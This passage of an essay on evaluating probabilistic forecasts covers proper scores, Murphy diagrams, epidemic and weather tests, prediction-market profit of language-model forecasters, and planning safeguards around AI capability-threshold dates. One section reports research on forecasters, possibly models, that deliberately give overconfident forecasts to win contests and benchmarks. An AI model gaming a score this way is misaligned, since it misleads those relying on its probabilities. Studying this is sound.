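Both are perfectly calibrated, since 10 of 50 is 20%, 6 of 10 is 60% and 4 of 90 is 4.44%. But A rules out half of the thresholds without distinguishing among the rest, while B identifies a few that models will probably cross and gives little information about the others.

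B wins on both standard scores. The Brier scores are 0.080 for A and 0.062 for B, and the log scores are 0.250 and 0.231. The total expense of acting on each set of forecasts, in units of L, gives a more complicated picture:

| Cost ratio (c) | Expense using A | Expense using B | Cheaper forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0L | 2.0L | A |
| 5% | 2.5L | 4.5L | A |
| 10% | 5.0L | 5.0L | Equal |
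| 30% | 10.0L | 7.0L | B |
| 50% | 10.0L | 9.0L | B |
| 70% | 10.0L | 10.0L | Equal |

At a cost ratio of 5%, a user of A's forecasts protects against the 50 thresholds at 20%, which costs 50 × 0.05L = 2.5L, and misses no crossings. A user of B's forecasts protects against only the ten likeliest thresholds, which costs 0.5L, and loses 4L on the four crossings that B had put at 4.44%, for a total of 4.5L. At a cost ratio of 30%, none of A's probabilities is high enough to justify protection, so A's user loses L on each of the ten crossings, or 10L in total. B's user still protects against the ten likeliest thresholds, which now costs 3L, and loses 4L on the same four crossings, for a total of 7L.

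For any cost ratio between 4.44% and 20%, A's user pays 50cL and B's user pays 10cL + 4L. These are equal at c = 10%, so within this range A's user pays less below 10% and B's user pays less above it. The developer for whom a safeguard costs $2 million and an unprotected crossing costs $40 million has a ratio of 5%, and would have spent $100 million using A's forecasts and $180 million using B's. Always building the safeguard would have cost $200 million, so B's forecasts, despite their better scores, would have saved this developer only a tenth of that amount.

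B still ranks first on both scores because its advantage at cost ratios above 10% outweighs A's advantage below 10%. With even weights, B's advantage is nine times as large as A's, mainly because the range above 10% is so much wider. With the log score's weights, it is only 1.6 times as large, so A comes much closer to ranking first. A score that averaged only over cost ratios below 10% would reverse the order.

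Neither forecaster has made an identifiable mistake. Recalibrating them would not help, and a larger sample with the same proportions would give the same scores. A is better for people whose protection costs little relative to what they stand to lose, and B is better for everyone else.

### Murphy diagrams and dominance

A table that compares forecasters at a few cost ratios may not show changes in their ranking between those ratios. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss at every cost ratio, which they call a Murphy diagram after Allan Murphy, who studied several versions of it in 1977. They measure the loss as regret, so a perfect forecaster's curve lies at zero.

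In the example, A's average regret per threshold rises linearly from zero to 0.08 at a cost ratio of 20%, then falls linearly back to zero at 100%. B's rises more steeply to 0.04 at 4.44% and stays there until 60%, where it joins A's curve. The curves cross at 10%. The area under each curve, 0.040 for A and 0.031 for B, is half the forecaster's Brier score. At a cost ratio of 50%, the height of each curve is half the share of cases in which the forecaster was on the wrong side of 50%.

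When one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster dominates the second. The dominant forecaster does at least as well under every proper score, because a proper score is a weighted average of the losses along the curve, with no negative weights. The same forecaster also does at least as well for every user with a protect-or-wait decision. If the curves cross, some proper scores will disagree about which forecaster is better, such as one that puts all its weight to the left of the crossing and one that puts it all to the right.

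Although there are infinitely many cost ratios, checking for dominance takes only a finite number of comparisons. As the cost ratio varies between two neighbouring probabilities stated by the forecasters, users' actions stay the same, so each forecaster's average regret follows a straight line. If one line is lower at both ends of such an interval, it is lower throughout. Ehm and colleagues show that it is enough to compare the curves at each stated probability and immediately below it.

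They applied this check to artificial data that Merkle and Steyvers had designed to resemble a real forecasting project that collected predictions from the public. In the data, ten forecasters each gave probabilities for 21 world events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs, and the order of the other 42 pairs depended on the weights. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of cost ratios, but four others each had the lowest loss at other ratios, including one who was best only for users with ratios between 2% and 4%. With only 21 events, some of these changes in ranking would be due to chance even in real data.

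Sampling error also affects apparent dominance. Ehm and colleagues compared a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model that predicted US recessions from interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the survey had a lower average loss at every cost ratio. The 95% confidence bands excluded a tie at small cost ratios, but not across the whole range. The bands were also pointwise, each applying to a single cost ratio, so they give weaker support for a claim about all cost ratios together. A record of ten capability thresholds would produce much wider bands than 186 quarters, so an evaluator should not read much into a single crossing or the lack of one.

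The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, another common plot, can show the same disagreement if the forecasters are calibrated. It plots the share of events that a forecaster catches against the share of non-events that get a warning, as the user lowers the probability at which they act. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasters cross as many times as their Murphy curves do. A's and B's ROC curves cross once. If forecasters are not calibrated, the two plots can conflict, because ROC curves depend only on the order of a forecaster's probabilities. A forecaster who halved every probability would keep the same ROC curve but could cause many more users to wait when they should protect.

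Ehm and colleagues extend the method to single-number forecasts, such as a date. Suppose a forecaster predicts a crossing at the end of 2029 and it comes at the end of 2027. The forecast would have misled any user with a deadline between those dates, such as one who needed to know whether the crossing would come by the end of 2028. A quantile loss adds up these errors with equal weight on every deadline. If a forecast costs 1 per month for being too early and 9 for being too late, each misled user adds 0.1 to the score when it is too early and 0.9 when it is too late. Other scores for the same quantile give some deadlines more weight. The Murphy diagram for quantiles has deadlines on its horizontal axis instead of cost ratios, and one forecaster dominates another if the first has no greater loss at any deadline.

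No equally simple method covers every score for a full probability distribution. Ehm and colleagues conclude from earlier mathematical results that a convenient family of elementary scores does not appear feasible when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as zero, one, or at least two incidents. An evaluator can still draw a separate Murphy diagram for each yes-or-no question about the count, such as whether there will be at least two incidents, but a forecaster who dominates on one question may lose on another.

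### When all proper scores agree

The choice of score does not change the long-run ranking of two forecasters if three conditions all hold, as Patton (2014) proves in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*. First, the forecasters' information is nested, meaning that one has everything the other has, plus something useful. Second, any models they use are correctly specified, meaning that they can express the true relation between the information and the outcome. Third, the models are free of the error that comes from estimating parameters from limited data. The forecaster with the lower expected loss under one consistent score then has the lower expected loss under all of them. A score is consistent for a mean or a quantile if reporting the true value minimizes expected loss. The result holds for means, quantiles and, under proper scores, full distributions.

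For yes-or-no events, any user given the better-informed forecaster's information could ignore the extra information and act exactly as they would have acted on the other forecast. Having it therefore cannot raise their lowest expected loss. Since this is true at every cost ratio, the better-informed forecaster dominates.

A and B meet two of the conditions. Their probabilities are correct given what each of them knows, but neither knows everything that the other does. Suppose a third forecaster, C, has both kinds of information, and B's ten most likely thresholds are all among the 50 to which A gave 20%. C gives 0% to A's 50 safe thresholds, 60% to B's ten, and 10% to the remaining 40, four of which models cross. C's forecasts cost a user exactly as much as A's at cost ratios below 10%, and as much as B's above 10%, so C dominates both. C's Brier score is only slightly better than B's, at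 0.060 to 0.062, but at a cost ratio of 5% using C's forecasts would cost 2.5L, compared with 4.5L for B's.

Patton shows with examples that breaking any one of the three conditions can reverse a ranking. To break the condition on information, he imagines one forecaster who sees a routine signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1, and another who sees a signal of crises that lower it by 5 and occur 5% of the time. Both make the best use of what they see. Scores with more weight on low outcomes favour the crisis forecaster, and scores with enough weight on high outcomes favour the other one. Estimation error can also reverse a ranking. When he fitted two models to three years of simulated monthly data, the correct but complicated model beat a simpler one under squared error but lost under scores with much more weight at one end of the scale, because it had three more parameters to estimate.

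Rankings also reversed for real forecasts of US inflation. Over 136 quarters, Patton found that a survey of professionals did slightly better than a survey of consumers under squared error, but the consumer survey did better under scores that put much more weight on high inflation. Ehm and colleagues found the same reversal in 129 quarters of almost the same data. They suggest that the consumers' forecasts had better matched a run of high inflation before 1992. But the confidence bands in that analysis included a tie everywhere, so the data do not show that either group was really better at any point. Among individual professionals, the ranking of one pair depended on the score, while in another pair the same forecaster did better under every score Patton tried.

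AI forecasters are unlikely to satisfy the three conditions. A developer's staff know about their own unreleased models, while outside researchers may know more about the developer's competitors, so neither group's information contains the other's. Any statistical model of dangerous capabilities also has to rely on a small number of past crossings. Proper scores will therefore probably not all rank such forecasters in the same order. They are more likely to agree when one forecaster knows everything the other does and more, for example when one has seen a model's test results and the other has seen only the public summary.

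Patton concludes that whoever asks for forecasts should announce the exact loss function in advance. A forecaster with an imperfect model has to choose where it should fit best, so asking only for a mean or a probability isn't enough. When he fitted a straight line to a curved relation, the best line depended on the score, even though every score he used rewarded the true mean. Ehm and colleagues agree that paid forecasters should know how they will be scored, but note that forecasts often serve many users, or users whose costs are unknown or confidential. They recommend Murphy diagrams for those cases. A regulator that commissions forecasts for one decision can follow Patton's advice. Someone who compares published forecasts of AI capabilities would do better to start with a Murphy diagram, though it doesn't show which forecaster to prefer where the curves cross.

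### Tests with epidemic and weather forecasts

The theory shows that rankings can change, but not how often they do. Researchers have tested this with forecasts of epidemics and weather, which already have a record of outcomes. The smallest change was a few models swapping places. The largest was in the test with the least data, where the two lowest-ranked models became the two highest.

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* reports the test with the most forecasters. The test uses forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 50 US states and Washington, DC, made 14 days ahead during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. The hypothetical decision is how to divide 15,000 units of a medical resource among these places, assuming each new patient needs one unit. The best plan under a forecast gives every place the same predicted probability of having enough.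 The allocation score is the number of patients who go without a unit under that plan but would have had one if the same supply had been divided with perfect knowledge of admissions.

The researchers compared it with the weighted interval score, a standard measure in epidemiology that combines quantile losses at many probability levels. A quantile loss also corresponds to a decision about how much of a resource to buy for a single place when each unit has a price and each shortage has a cost. The weighted interval score therefore averages over buyers with different cost ratios, but none of them has to take supplies from one state to give to another.

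This difference matters because an allocation depends on relative needs. Suppose a forecaster predicts exponentially distributed needs with means of 1 and 4 in two places. The best division of ten units is then two and eight. If the needs turn out to be 1 and 10, two patients in the second place go without. A perfect division would have left only one without, so the forecaster's score is 1. A forecaster who had predicted means of 2 and 8 would have divided the supply in the same way and received the same score. The two forecasters would get different weighted interval scores, although the difference between their forecasts doesn't matter to the person dividing the supply.

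For admissions on 3 January 2022, near the peak of the wave, the models' rankings on the two scores differed widely. The JHUAPL-Bucky model came second of ten on the weighted interval score and eighth on the allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the actual numbers in many states, but acting on them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. The CU-select model, which tended to predict too few admissions, came fourth on the weighted interval score and first on the allocation score because its forecasts better reflected the states' relative needs. Of the 45 pairs of models, 14 were in opposite orders on the two scores.

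Averaging over 13 weeks reduced the disagreement between the two scores. Among the nine models with forecasts for every week, only six of the 36 pairs changed order. The same four models filled the top four places on both scores, and the rank correlation was 0.83. JHUAPL-SLPHospEns, an ensemble of several models, had the best weighted interval score but came fourth on allocation, with an average of 526 avoidable shortages. The forecasting project's main ensemble was a close second on the weighted interval score and averaged 389 avoidable shortages. Here, the weighted interval score could separate the strong models from the weak ones, but it was less reliable for choosing among the strong ones.

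The allocation score also allowed the models to be compared with a rule that uses no forecast, which the weighted interval score did not. Dividing the supply in proportion to each state's population led to 464 avoidable shortages on average. The allocation score would have shown an official making this decision that eight of the nine models, all except the project's main ensemble, did worse than this simple rule.

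Some features of the test limit what it can show. Nobody actually divided 15,000 units, and the forecasters did not know that anyone would score them on allocation. The researchers had to reconstruct complete distributions from the 23 quantiles submitted for each state, and they acknowledge that doing this after the forecasts were submitted makes the score improper. The choice of 15,000 units seems to have mattered less, since the models' ranks were fairly stable when the researchers varied the supply from 200 to 60,000 units for the January forecasts.

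In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change with a protect-or-wait decision. At the start of a US flu season, a health authority must decide whether to prepare for a severe one, in which flu-like illness accounts for more than 6.6% of outpatient visits at its peak. They scored seven models by relative economic value, with a historical probability of 32% as the reference forecast, and averaged the scores over cost ratios from 5% to 95%. CU-BMA came first with 0.47, and ReichLab-KDE was second with 0.06. The other five had negative averages, four between −0.10 and −0.24 and CU-EAKFC-SIRS at −2.60.

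In an earlier evaluation with a modified log score, ReichLab-KDE came last of these seven models and CU-BMA second to last. These two were the best on value, even though ReichLab-KDE uses no data from the current season. The other five stayed in nearly the same order among themselves.

These changes rest on only seven usable seasons, and only one of them, 2017–18, was severe. CU-BMA gave that season a 54.5% chance of being severe, so at a cost ratio of 50% a user would have prepared for it and for no other season, which earns a perfect value score of 1. If the forecast had been 45%, the user would never have prepared, and the score at that ratio would have been 0. The log-score ranking also covered the project's seasonal forecasts generally, not just whether a season would be severe, so the two rankings partly measure different things.

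Averaging over cost ratios also has a large effect. A model that never prompted anyone to prepare would have a value score of −2.2 at a cost ratio of 5% and 0.6 at 30%. Large negative values at low cost ratios can therefore outweigh moderate gains elsewhere, which is how Gerlee and colleagues explain the other models' negative averages. An authority that knew its cost ratio was about 30% would have little use for this average.

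Another of the paper's results does not depend on the small sample. Two forecasters give normal distributions of the same width, one centred too high and the other too low by the same amount. If the true distribution is also normal, their expected log scores and weighted interval scores are equal. But if the forecasts lead to different actions, the user of the higher one prepares at a cost of C, and the user of the lower one waits and loses pL on average, where p is the true probability of a severe season. The difference in expected cost is C − pL. When the cost ratio C/L is below p, the forecast of too much illness costs its user less on average, even though the expected scores are equal.

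Weather forecasts provide far more data, and researchers can vary the costs while keeping the decision the same. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a conventional ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, on invented but plausible decisions at places across Europe. In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants that die below a certain temperature. Raeth and Ludwig varied both that temperature, from −4 to 4 °C, and how much worse it was to lose the plants than to protect them needlessly.

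The two models had nearly equal continuous ranked probability scores, a standard measure that adds up the Brier score over every possible temperature cut-off. For frost 15 days ahead, however, acting on the machine-learning model was up to 15% cheaper for growers with hardy plants and up to 11% more expensive for growers with more sensitive ones. A difference of a few degrees in the plants' tolerance reversed the ranking. Many growers would have seen smaller differences in cost.

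In a similar task about protecting people from heat, decisions based on the machine-learning model's ten-day forecasts cost up to 9% less, although the two models' general scores hardly differed. At the highest temperatures, the cost difference disappeared in much of central Europe. Neither model gave such heat a high enough probability there to justify protection, so both led to the same action and cost.

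The ranking changed least in a task about wind power. A wind farm promises to deliver some share of its capacity, in steps of 10%, and pays a penalty if it falls short. Using the machine-learning model's forecasts cost slightly less, in line with the model's general scores. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the farm's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds and penalizes errors similarly throughout, much as the continuous ranked probability score does. If they are right, a general score is a good substitute for a decision-based one when users' decisions are spread over the whole range of outcomes, but a poor one when they all depend on the same narrow part of it, as they do for a grower whose plants die at −3 °C.

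## Trading profit as a measure of forecast quality

The epidemic and weather tests used invented costs, whereas a bet has real ones. Researchers already rank AI systems by what their forecasts would earn in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents therefore roughly corresponds to a 20% chance. Deciding whether to buy at that price is the protect-or-wait decision with a cost ratio of 20%, except that other traders have set the ratio.

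### Profit and error in economic forecasts

In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, the economists Leitch and Tanner (1991) tried to explain why firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by standard error statistics. They calculated the profits from using forecasts and found only very weak relationships between profit and the error statistics.

Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, report that the forecasts were of Treasury bill rates and that larger errors often went with larger profits. Directional accuracy, which is how often a forecaster correctly predicts a rise or a fall, did correlate with profit.

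Scoring forecasts by trading profit makes sense for a trader who buys one unit when the forecast is above today's price and sells one when it is below. Suppose a price rises from 100 to 102. A forecast of 110 is wrong by 8 but earns the trader 2, while a forecast of 99 is wrong by 3 but loses 2. The contrast is more extreme in a teaching example from The Economics Network, where one forecast has a mean squared error of 11 and the other about 44,600, but only the second passes a test of whether it predicts direction.

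A trader who correctly predicts the direction of nine small price movements but is wrong about one crash can still lose money. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* therefore recommends a loss function that includes the size of each movement as well as its direction.

Dorfman and McIntosh agreed that economic measures were better than squared error, but they denied that a forecast's value equals the profit made using it. A user should pay only for the extra profit the forecast brings, and most users dislike risk. Dorfman and McIntosh proposed ranking forecasts by certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that a user would find as attractive as the risky profit.

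They tested this on three sets of hog-price forecasts from 1977 to 1992. Each quarter, a simulated trader followed whichever forecast had done best over the past year. Choosing by mean squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, choosing by past profit earned $669, and choosing by certainty equivalent earned $669 to $911, depending on the trader's assumed risk aversion. But quarterly profits had a standard deviation of more than $2,000, so each average over the 64 quarters has a standard error of about $260, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

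### Prophet Arena

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, applied the profit measure to language models. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes 20 new events a day from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model receives the same news reports and current market prices and gives a probability for each possible outcome. The published results cover 1,367 events that had resolved by 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports.

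The benchmark then simulates a $1 bet on every contract, for the event if the model's probability is above the price and against it otherwise. The average return is the amount paid back per dollar, so 1 means breaking even. The researchers evaluated 23 models and model settings, and also a "market baseline" that simply repeats the price. Here are some of the results, with ranks out of 24:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Average return | Rank |
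|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 | 6 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 | 14 |

Eighteen of the 23 models had Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.208. Every model saw the prices, but that may not explain why the scores were so close. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports a similarly narrow range, 0.183 to 0.192, for four Claude models that saw neither prices nor news.

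None of the models broke even. Their ranking by return is also much less certain than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.1, which came first, runs from 0.889 to 1.075 and overlaps with Grok-4's. Equal dollar bets make returns volatile because a dollar buys many more contracts at a low price. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a case in which o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid nine times the stake, enough to cover eight losing bets.

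The market baseline's return of 0.899 also shows a flaw in the betting rule. Someone whose forecast equals the price has no reason to bet, but the benchmark makes them bet on everything and records a 10% loss.

### How accuracy turns into profit

Yang and colleagues give a simple example in which the forecast with the better expected Brier score loses money on average. An event has a true probability of 60%, and the contract costs 50 cents. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The 45% forecast has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 compared with 0.33, but anyone using it bets against the event and loses an average of 10 cents per contract. Anyone using the 90% forecast bets on the event and gains an average of 10 cents. A forecast is profitable on average if it is on the same side of the price as the true probability, but it has to be closer to the true probability than the price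 is to beat the price on expected Brier score.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out the exact relation. One of them, Nicole Kagan, works at Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi benefits if people believe that good forecasters can make money there. The mathematics can be checked independently of that interest. Their main result is

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

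The score gap is how much better the forecast's expected score is than the price's. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. The liquidity loss is the extra cost of a large order, which uses up the cheapest offers and must be filled at higher prices after that.

The equation holds if the bettor chooses the size of the bet to suit the score. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, this means buying 2(p − q) contracts, where p is the forecast and q is the price. A negative number means betting against the event. If the true probability is t, then before any liquidity loss

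2(p − q)(t − q) = [(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)².

The left side is the number of contracts times the average profit per contract. On the right, the term in square brackets is the score gap and the last term is the divergence. For the 90% forecast above, the score gap is −0.08 and the divergence is 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.08 even though the forecast is less accurate than the price.

The divergence comes from buying every contract at the same price. If the price instead rose steadily from q to p as the bettor bought, the expected profit would equal the score gap. Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that raises the price in this way, and there the liquidity loss cancels the divergence. Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers. If enough people are selling at q, the bettor gets all the contracts at that price and keeps the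 difference.

Gu and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has a matching betting strategy, called proper betting. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who correctly believes p, where higher is better. The bettor's position is the slope of G at the forecast minus its slope at the price. For each outcome i, with forecast pᵢ and price qᵢ, the bettor buys 2(pᵢ − qᵢ) contracts under the Brier score and ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ under the log score. If the forecast scores better than the price on the chosen score, the matching bet has a positive expected profit, as long as the liquidity loss is no larger than the divergence.

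A second theorem shows that proper betting is essentially the only strategy with this guarantee. Other strategies that have it must approach the same bet, apart from its scale, as the forecast approaches the price. For a single yes-or-no event this is a weak requirement, since any bet on the correct side will do. It matters more when there are three or more outcomes, as in their example of an accurate forecaster who loses money:

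| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True probability | Kelly position | Brier position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 80% | 10% | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 10% | +2.20 | +0.44 |
| 3 | 4% | 10% | 80% | −0.60 | −0.12 |

The Kelly criterion sizes bets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, assuming the forecast is right. Here, the bettor following it divides $1 among the outcomes in proportion to the forecast. The table omits a set of one contract on each outcome, because the set costs $1 and always pays $1.

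The forecast has a better Brier score than the price, but the Kelly bettor loses 28 cents on average while the Brier bettor gains 14. Both gain by betting against outcome 1, which is overpriced, and lose by betting against outcome 3, which is underpriced. The Kelly position depends on the ratio of forecast to price, so it is three times as large on outcome 3 as on outcome 1. The Brier position depends on the difference between them, and most of it is in bets that gain on average.

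This example is weaker evidence against Kelly betting than it seems, because the same forecaster also does worse than the price on the log score (2.73 compared with 2.09). When outcome i happens, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/qᵢ, so the expected growth in log wealth is exactly the forecaster's advantage on the log score. A forecaster who beat the price on that score would make money with Kelly bets in a market without trading costs. To profit, forecasters need a betting rule that matches the score on which they beat the price.

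Betting only on the outcome where the forecast and the price differ most can also fail. In another of their examples, the forecaster gives 61% to an outcome priced at 10% whose true probability is 5%, so the bettor loses an average of 5 cents per contract. The forecaster still beats the price on the Brier score, mainly by giving 39% to an outcome priced at 89% whose true probability is 10%.

### Returns for newer models

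Gu and colleagues tested proper betting on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The simulation used recorded prices and assumed that the bets wouldn't move them. These are some of the results for Brier bets, as percentages of the money staked:

| Forecaster | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
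| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | −37.5 | +32.0 | −5.5 |

Five of the 18 were more accurate than the market price, and they earned between 26% and 39%. Much of this profit came from how they sized their bets. If they had bet the same amount on every contract, as in Prophet Arena, they would have earned only about 2% to 9%. That is still better than the models of 2025, all of which lost money, and it fits other evidence of progress. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a forecasting tournament in which the lead of professional forecasters over a team of the ten best AI systems was too small to be statistically significant.

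Profit follows accuracy only loosely. GPT-5.5 (B) was less accurate than the market price but made a statistically significant profit. Qwen 3.5+ (B) had the largest accuracy deficit per forecast of all 18 forecasters and still ranked ninth on returns, though its confidence interval includes a loss. The forecasters answered different sets of questions, so neither ranking is a strict comparison. An experiment avoided this problem by having four artificial forecasters cover the same markets. All four had the same Brier score, slightly worse than the market price's, but their losses from Brier bets ranged from 30% to 77%.

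Kelly betting did worst in the simulation and wiped out many of the bettors, but the comparison seems unfair. For a bet against an event with forecast p and price q, the Kelly stake should be (q − p)/q of the bettor's money, but the formula in the paper divides by 1 − q. With a forecast of 50% and a price of 90%, the paper's formula gives a stake of four times the bettor's money instead of 44% of it, which was possible because the simulation allowed borrowing.

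The researchers also ran a live trial on Kalshi in April and May 2026. A trading agent based on Gemini 3 turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days, after $26 in fees. The 80% return falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades. The trial shows that the strategy can be profitable after real trading costs on a small scale, but it was too short to show what the strategy would earn in the long run, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

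### Profit is not usefulness

In August 2026, Kalshi traders were betting on which company's model would lead a coding leaderboard at the end of the year. The news outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) that the price implied a nearly 60% chance for Anthropic, while the median forecast of an eight-member panel was 35%. If the true chance was 50%, the price was the better forecast, but someone who believed the panel and bet against Anthropic would have had an expected profit.

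A regulator's losses depend on the harm from a dangerous capability and the cost of safeguards, neither of which affects a trader's profit. Consider again the developer who can pay $2 million for a safeguard against a $40 million loss, and so has a cost ratio of 5%. Suppose that the forecast is exactly right in each of these cases and that the trader makes a Brier bet:

| Price | Forecast | Trader's expected profit | Developer's saving compared with acting on the price | Developer's saving compared with waiting |
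|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | $0.08 | None | $30 million |
| 8% | 3% | $0.005 | $0.8 million | None |
| 20% | 20% | None | None | $6 million |

The 80% forecast earns 16 times as much as the 3% forecast, which earns almost nothing. But only the 3% forecast changes the decision of a developer who was already following the price. The price is above 5%, so this developer would have built the safeguard anyway, and only a forecast below 5% gives a reason not to.

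The 20% forecast matches the market price, so trading on it earns nothing. It would still save $6 million on average for a developer who would otherwise have waited. Relative economic value counts this saving if the developer's alternative was to wait, but trading profit never does. Leaving it out is reasonable if the price is public and the developer trusts it, because the forecaster has then added nothing. But many decisions about AI concern events that have no market, where a forecaster as good as a market price would be valuable.

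Which forecasts are more useful also depends on the bettor's attitude to risk. In another example from Yang and colleagues, contracts for and against an event both cost 50 cents. One forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is wrong, say, 1% of the time. Another is perfectly calibrated but much vaguer, saying 67% three-quarters of the time and 0% otherwise. The confident forecaster has a far better Brier score and a higher average profit. But a Kelly bettor who believed the confident forecasts would stake everything each time and eventually lose it all, while the same bettor's wealth would grow with the vaguer forecasts. A regulator guarding against a catastrophe may be more like the Kelly bettor than like a bettor who cares only about average profit.

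Trading records also come mostly from short-term questions. The agent in the live trial considered only markets due to close within 2 to 14 days, because longer ones would have tied up its money. A contract on whether a model will cross a capability threshold by 2029 could tie up a trader's money for years. A good record on next week's events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting events that far ahead.

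### Taking risks to win

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a proper score may not reward honesty if forecasters mainly want to finish first. Suppose a contest has 20 questions about AI, and all the answers will be yes if a certain training method keeps working and no if it doesn't. The chance that it keeps working is 50%. Nine honest forecasters say 50% to every question and are certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. A tenth says 90% to every question and gets 0.01 if the method keeps working or 0.81 if it doesn't. The tenth forecaster's expected score is 0.41, which is much worse (lower is better), but they have an even chance of winning the contest outright.

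Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who did this: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". A benchmark can reward the same behaviour without anyone intending it. If developers test many models with different biases, the top scorer may be the one whose overconfident forecasts happened to match events in the test period. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble like this on purpose.

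Ranking by profit has the same problem, because a trader can increase the chance of a spectacular return by making large, related bets. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a return that large. A bettor with no advantage has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money by 57,000, so tens of thousands of people would have to try before one was likely to succeed. The same bettor can have up to a 56% chance of an 80% return, so a single gain of that size is weak evidence of skill without a record of the risks taken.

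Paleka and colleagues recommend adjusting returns for risk and testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess about a major event can't decide the result. They also favour live trading as a final test of a forecasting system. Separate periods are hard to find for dangerous capabilities, because a single development, such as a much cheaper way to train models, could bring forward several crossing dates at once. A forecaster who had bet on that development would look skilled on all of them.

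## Forecasts of when a capability threshold will be crossed

A developer that receives a forecast of a crossing date must decide when to have its safeguards ready. If they are ready too early, it pays for protection it doesn't need yet. If they are ready too late, a dangerous model goes unprotected, and the loss is usually far greater. The best date to plan for is therefore well before the forecast's median, and following the forecaster with the more accurate median may lead to larger losses.

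### Choosing a readiness date

With the same costs as before, 1 for each month early and 9 for each month late, delaying readiness by a month saves 1 if no model has crossed the threshold yet and costs 9 if one has. Expected cost is therefore lowest if the safeguard is ready at the forecast's 10% quantile. If that is month 6 and the safeguard takes four months to build, work should start in month 2. If it takes eighteen months, the developer should have started a year ago, and the best remaining choice is to start now.

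Suppose forecasters X and Y each give a distribution for the same threshold, and a model crosses it in month 10:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Month 15 | Month 12 |
| 10% quantile | Month 6 | Month 11 |
| Error of the median | 5 months | 2 months |
| Cost of planning on the 10% quantile | 4 | 9 |
| Cost of planning on the median | 45 | 18 |

A developer who planned on X's 10% quantile had safeguards ready four months early, at a cost of 4, while one who planned on Y's was a month late, at a cost of 9. Ranking the two forecasts by their medians would favor Y, whose median is closer. X's advantage depends on using its 10% quantile, since planning on its median would have cost 45, the worst result in the table.

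One crossing can't establish that X is the better forecaster. Planning on X costs less if the crossing comes before the middle of month 10, and planning on Y costs less if it comes later. Had it come in month 13, the costs would have been 7 for X and 2 for Y. A calibrated forecaster should see one crossing in ten arrive before the 10% quantile, so a single miss by a month is weak evidence against Y. The probability Y gave to a crossing by month 10 is stronger evidence. If both distributions are bell-shaped, that probability was about 0.5%, compared with 24% for X. Even so, a fair comparison needs many crossings. After 20 independent crossings, a forecaster whose 10% quantiles are exactly right still has a 12% chance of having seen none arrive before those quantiles.

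### Scoring a forecast before the crossing

Many of these forecasts will be scored before any model has crossed the threshold, when the scorer knows only that the event has not happened yet. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, worked out which kinds of forecast can still be scored fairly. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where a river has often not reached flood level by the end of a seven-day flood forecast.

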